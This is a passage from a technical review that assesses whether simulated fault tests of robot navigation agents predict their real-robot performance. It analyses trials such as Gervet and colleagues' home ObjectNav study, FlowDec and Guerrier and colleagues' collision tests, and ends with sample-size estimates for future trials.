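With only nine agents, the 95% confidence interval for the success correlation runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 simulator settings using the same agents and room they report results for, so the correlation would probably be lower with other agents or rooms. The best setting had no movement noise, and they suspect that their noise model, which came from PyRobot, doesn't match the real robot. RobustNav's movement tests also include PyRobot noise, so those results may not carry over well to real robots.

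Studies of robot arms have found even higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores and results from 752 real attempts to pick up objects. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.99 across eight policies, and the correlation rose with more trials. In *DREAM* (2026), simulation ranked three policies correctly on both tasks but mostly underestimated their success rates by 7 to 14 points. However, these correlations all compare policies on ordinary tasks, without deliberate faults.

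### Object search in real homes

In 2022, Gervet and colleagues tested three kinds of ObjectNav agent on a wheeled robot in six homes, with 60 episodes for each. The modular agent was that of Chaplot and colleagues. The classical one built the same map but always explored the nearest unknown area. Success rates in percent were:

| Agent | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81 | 90 |
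| Classical | 78 | 80 |
| End-to-end | 77 | 23 |

The simulated scores differ by only 4 points and did not predict that the end-to-end agent would fail in most real episodes. The gap between the modular and classical agents is less certain because it is 6 successes out of 60.

Gervet and colleagues had chosen this end-to-end agent after testing four versions in one real home and its simulated replica. One version succeeded in 80% of the simulated episodes but failed all 10 real ones, while another succeeded in 50% of the simulated episodes and 3 of the 10 real ones. They conclude that design choices, such as training the object detector on simulated images, can overfit to simulation. The first version's drop from 80% to zero supports this. The reversed ranking is much weaker evidence, because a difference between 3 and 0 successes in ten attempts could easily be due to chance.

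They also report a sim-to-real correlation, but calculate it separately for each agent, over its episodes, rather than across agents. The result is hard to interpret because this correlation is undefined for an agent that fails every real episode, yet they give values of 0.20 and 0.30 for two such agents.

The causes of failure differed too. In simulation, the modular agent failed in 18.6% of episodes, and more than half of those failures came from mislabelled objects. On the robot, the depth sensor caused five of the six failures and mislabelling caused none. For example, noisy depth readings could make a doorway appear blocked on the map, and mirrors and televisions gave false readings. An engineer who relied on the simulated failures would have improved the object detector rather than the depth sensing.

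NavTrust's depth corruptions test this weakness, and random depth noise made VLFM fail completely. But the modular agent of Gervet and colleagues, which also plans on a map built from depth, succeeded in 90% of episodes with an ordinary depth camera. They had smoothed the readings and discarded everything beyond 4 m. NavTrust may therefore test the right fault, but at a much higher severity than a robot with well-filtered depth would encounter.

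The 2022 result for end-to-end agents is now mainly of historical interest, because later work showed that such agents can transfer to real robots. Phone2Proc's colour-only agents succeeded in most of their real episodes. With FAINT, the route-following agent of Suomela and colleagues, the version trained in simulation had a success rate on a wheeled robot 31 points higher than the version trained on real recordings. The 2022 experiment is still a reason not to assume that a good simulated score is enough.

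### Robot trials with deliberate image faults

Jiang and colleagues ran two of NavTrust's agents, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav, on a wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean images, each reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed both with noisy low-light images and when frames went black at random, while ETPNav took 50 and 52 steps, respectively. After training on corrupted images, ETPNav needed 42 and 46 steps, respectively.

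Neither the paper nor the project's website gives the number of runs behind these figures, and each may well come from a single run. In simulation, Uni-NaVid fails in 41% of episodes even with clean images and English instructions. An agent with that failure rate would fail both of two independent runs about 17% of the time without any camera fault. If each figure comes from a single run, ETPNav's improvement from 50 to 42 steps would also be very weak evidence, since one wrong turn could add eight steps.

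The agent that did better in each comparison on the real robot was also the one that did better in simulation. ETPNav, which has a depth sensor, coped better with bad colour images. Uni-NaVid coped better when the researchers hid words in the instruction or rewrote it in a professional style. If each of the four comparisons were a coin toss, all four would match the simulation one time in sixteen. Jiang and colleagues did not test depth faults on the robot, although these had the largest effects in simulation.

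Zhang and Chen give proper counts for FlowDec, their image-repair network. They ran NaVid on a four-legged robot with and without FlowDec, 20 times on each of four tasks. The numbers of successes were:

| Task | NaVid alone | With FlowDec |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Indoor 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Outdoor 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Outdoor 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Total out of 80 | 14 | 25 |

FlowDec raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 26.5 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The repair probably helps, but its benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large. If the true success rates were 17.5% and 31%, a new trial would need about 150 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

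The robot moved through real rooms in the indoor tasks, but the fault was synthetic Gaussian noise. Only the outdoor tasks had natural faults, which were changing light and motion blur. Success on the outdoor tasks rose from 9 to 14 out of 40, and the uncertainty interval for that change runs from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 31.

The trial also can't be used to measure how much the faults harmed NaVid, because Zhang and Chen did not run the same tasks with clean images. Its success rates can't be compared with the simulated ones either, because a robot run counted as a success only within 0.5 m of the goal, compared with 3 m in simulation.

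### Collisions and similar-looking places

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models (GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer) on real robots. Like FAINT, these models repeat a recorded route by steering from one stored image to the next. The tests used a tracked robot and a four-legged one in a corridor, an office, a stairwell, a space with several similar doorways, and a snowy car park.

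The tracked robot had no collision avoidance of its own, and a run ended at the first contact. These were the numbers of runs with a collision:

| Model | Straight corridor | Office loop |
|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | – |

The corridor route was less than 4 m long, yet three of the five models hit something. Guerrier and colleagues attribute this to training data with too few examples of collisions and recoveries, and to the models not representing the shape of obstacles. They did not retrain a model to test either explanation.

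NoMaD collided more often than GNM in the corridor but less often in the office. If the ranking can change from one real building to another, tests in a simulated replica of a single building can't establish which model collides less often in general.

Simulated success rates can also count runs with collisions as successes, as RobustNav's did under motion drift. If RobustNav had also ended runs at the first contact, many of those successes would have been failures.

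Models also confused similar places. On one route, the four-legged robot had to leave through one door and enter the third door on the left. NoMaD and CrossFormer each signalled that they had reached the goal in all five runs, but they ended an average of 8 m and 11 m away, respectively. Simulating blur or dirt would not reveal this weakness, because it appears even with a clean camera.

To test motion blur and sun flare, Guerrier and colleagues altered the stored route images and left the live camera images clean. They used only GNM and ViNT, the two models that had succeeded in the corridor. The models recognised the goal in 8 of 12 runs with altered images, compared with 6 of 6 with clean ones. ViNT ended slightly closer to the goal with either alteration than without. These results apply to a robot whose route images were recorded in poor conditions. A dirty lens during the drive could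 do more harm, because it would also affect the images the model uses to avoid obstacles.

### Which faults dominate

Wang, Fang and colleagues argue that unstable images and vague instructions are the main obstacles for VLN agents on real robots. Their evidence on image faults comes from simulation, where blur and a swaying camera did far more harm than changes in light or camera height.

That order depends on the strengths Wang, Fang and colleagues chose. Darkening the image by 80% lowered StreamVLN's score by about 4 points, and raising the camera by 0.6 m lowered it by 7. To simulate a swaying camera, they turned the view 40° left and 40° right on alternate steps. Few robots sway that much, and a milder sway might do less harm than darkening the image. They describe all these settings as deliberately challenging, but did not match them to measurements from a robot.

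Their trials on a walking humanoid robot had no controlled faults. Each agent attempted 20 instructions three times, spread over an office, a gym, a lobby and an outdoor area:

| Agent | Success in simulation (%) | Successes in 60 robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 37.4 | 7 |
| StreamVLN | 56.9 | 16 |
| JanusVLN | 60.5 | 9 |
| StereoNav | 72.8 or 81.1, depending on training | 37 |

The models rank similarly in both columns, except that JanusVLN leads StreamVLN in simulation and trails it on the robot. That difference of seven successes out of 60 could be chance. But blur harmed JanusVLN much more than StreamVLN in simulation, and a walking robot shakes its camera, so blur is a plausible cause. Comparing the blur in images recorded during successful and failed runs would help check this. StereoNav's large lead is harder to interpret because StereoNav also received the target's approximate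 location.

Every agent succeeded less often on the robot than in simulation. Part of the drop may come from a stricter definition of success, since the robot had to stop within 1.5 m of the goal instead of 3 m.

### What the trials support, and how many runs a test needs

The evidence best supports using simulation to identify, in broad terms, which faults matter. Simulation correctly suggests that an agent with only a colour camera is vulnerable when that camera fails, and that depth errors can ruin a map. The robot trials don't establish a finer ranking, such as whether blur is worse than low light.

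Simulated rankings of clean performance can hold on real robots if the simulator handles collisions realistically and the agents differ enough. Rankings by robustness remain largely untested, because only NavTrust's four comparisons test the same agents with the same faults both in simulation and on real robots. None of the trials supports using the performance drop in simulation to estimate the drop on a real robot.

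A better test is feasible but slow. If an agent succeeds at rate $r_0$ without a fault and $r_k$ with it, and makes $n$ runs in each condition, the standard error of its loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_0(1-r_0) + r_k(1-r_k)}{n}}$$

With success rates near 50%, this is 10 points for 50 runs per condition, so the 95% interval extends about 20 points either way. The table gives the number of robot runs for three questions, with an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference in the first and third:

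| Question | Runs per condition | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fault cut success from 60% to 30%? | 42 | 84 |
| How large is one agent's loss, to within 10 points either way? | 192 | 384 |
| Which of two agents loses more, if their losses differ by 20 points? | 196 | 784 |

Completing 784 runs would take 78 hours at the six minutes per run that Kadian and colleagues needed, or 196 hours at the 15 minutes that Gervet and colleagues needed. Estimating a correlation across agents also requires many agents, about 27 to narrow the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 to between about 0.6 and 0.9.

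These totals assume independent runs. Repeating an instruction in the same room adds less information than trying a new one elsewhere. If each instruction is run three times and the outcomes of those repeats have a correlation of 0.5, 60 runs give about as much information as 30 independent ones. Running every route both with and without the fault would reduce the number of runs needed, because differences in route difficulty would affect both conditions equally.

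Researchers already have most of what they need for such a test. *NavArena* (2026) runs GNM, ViNT, NoMaD and NaviBridger in simulated reconstructions of scanned scenes, and Guerrier and colleagues ran the same four models on robots. A team could scan a real building, then test the models in both the building and its simulated reconstruction with a smeared lens or dimmed lamps. On the robot, the smear and the dim light should be physical, with the camera's automatic exposure left on. If a program added the same artificial noise to both sets of images, the test couldn't show whether that noise resembles a real fault.
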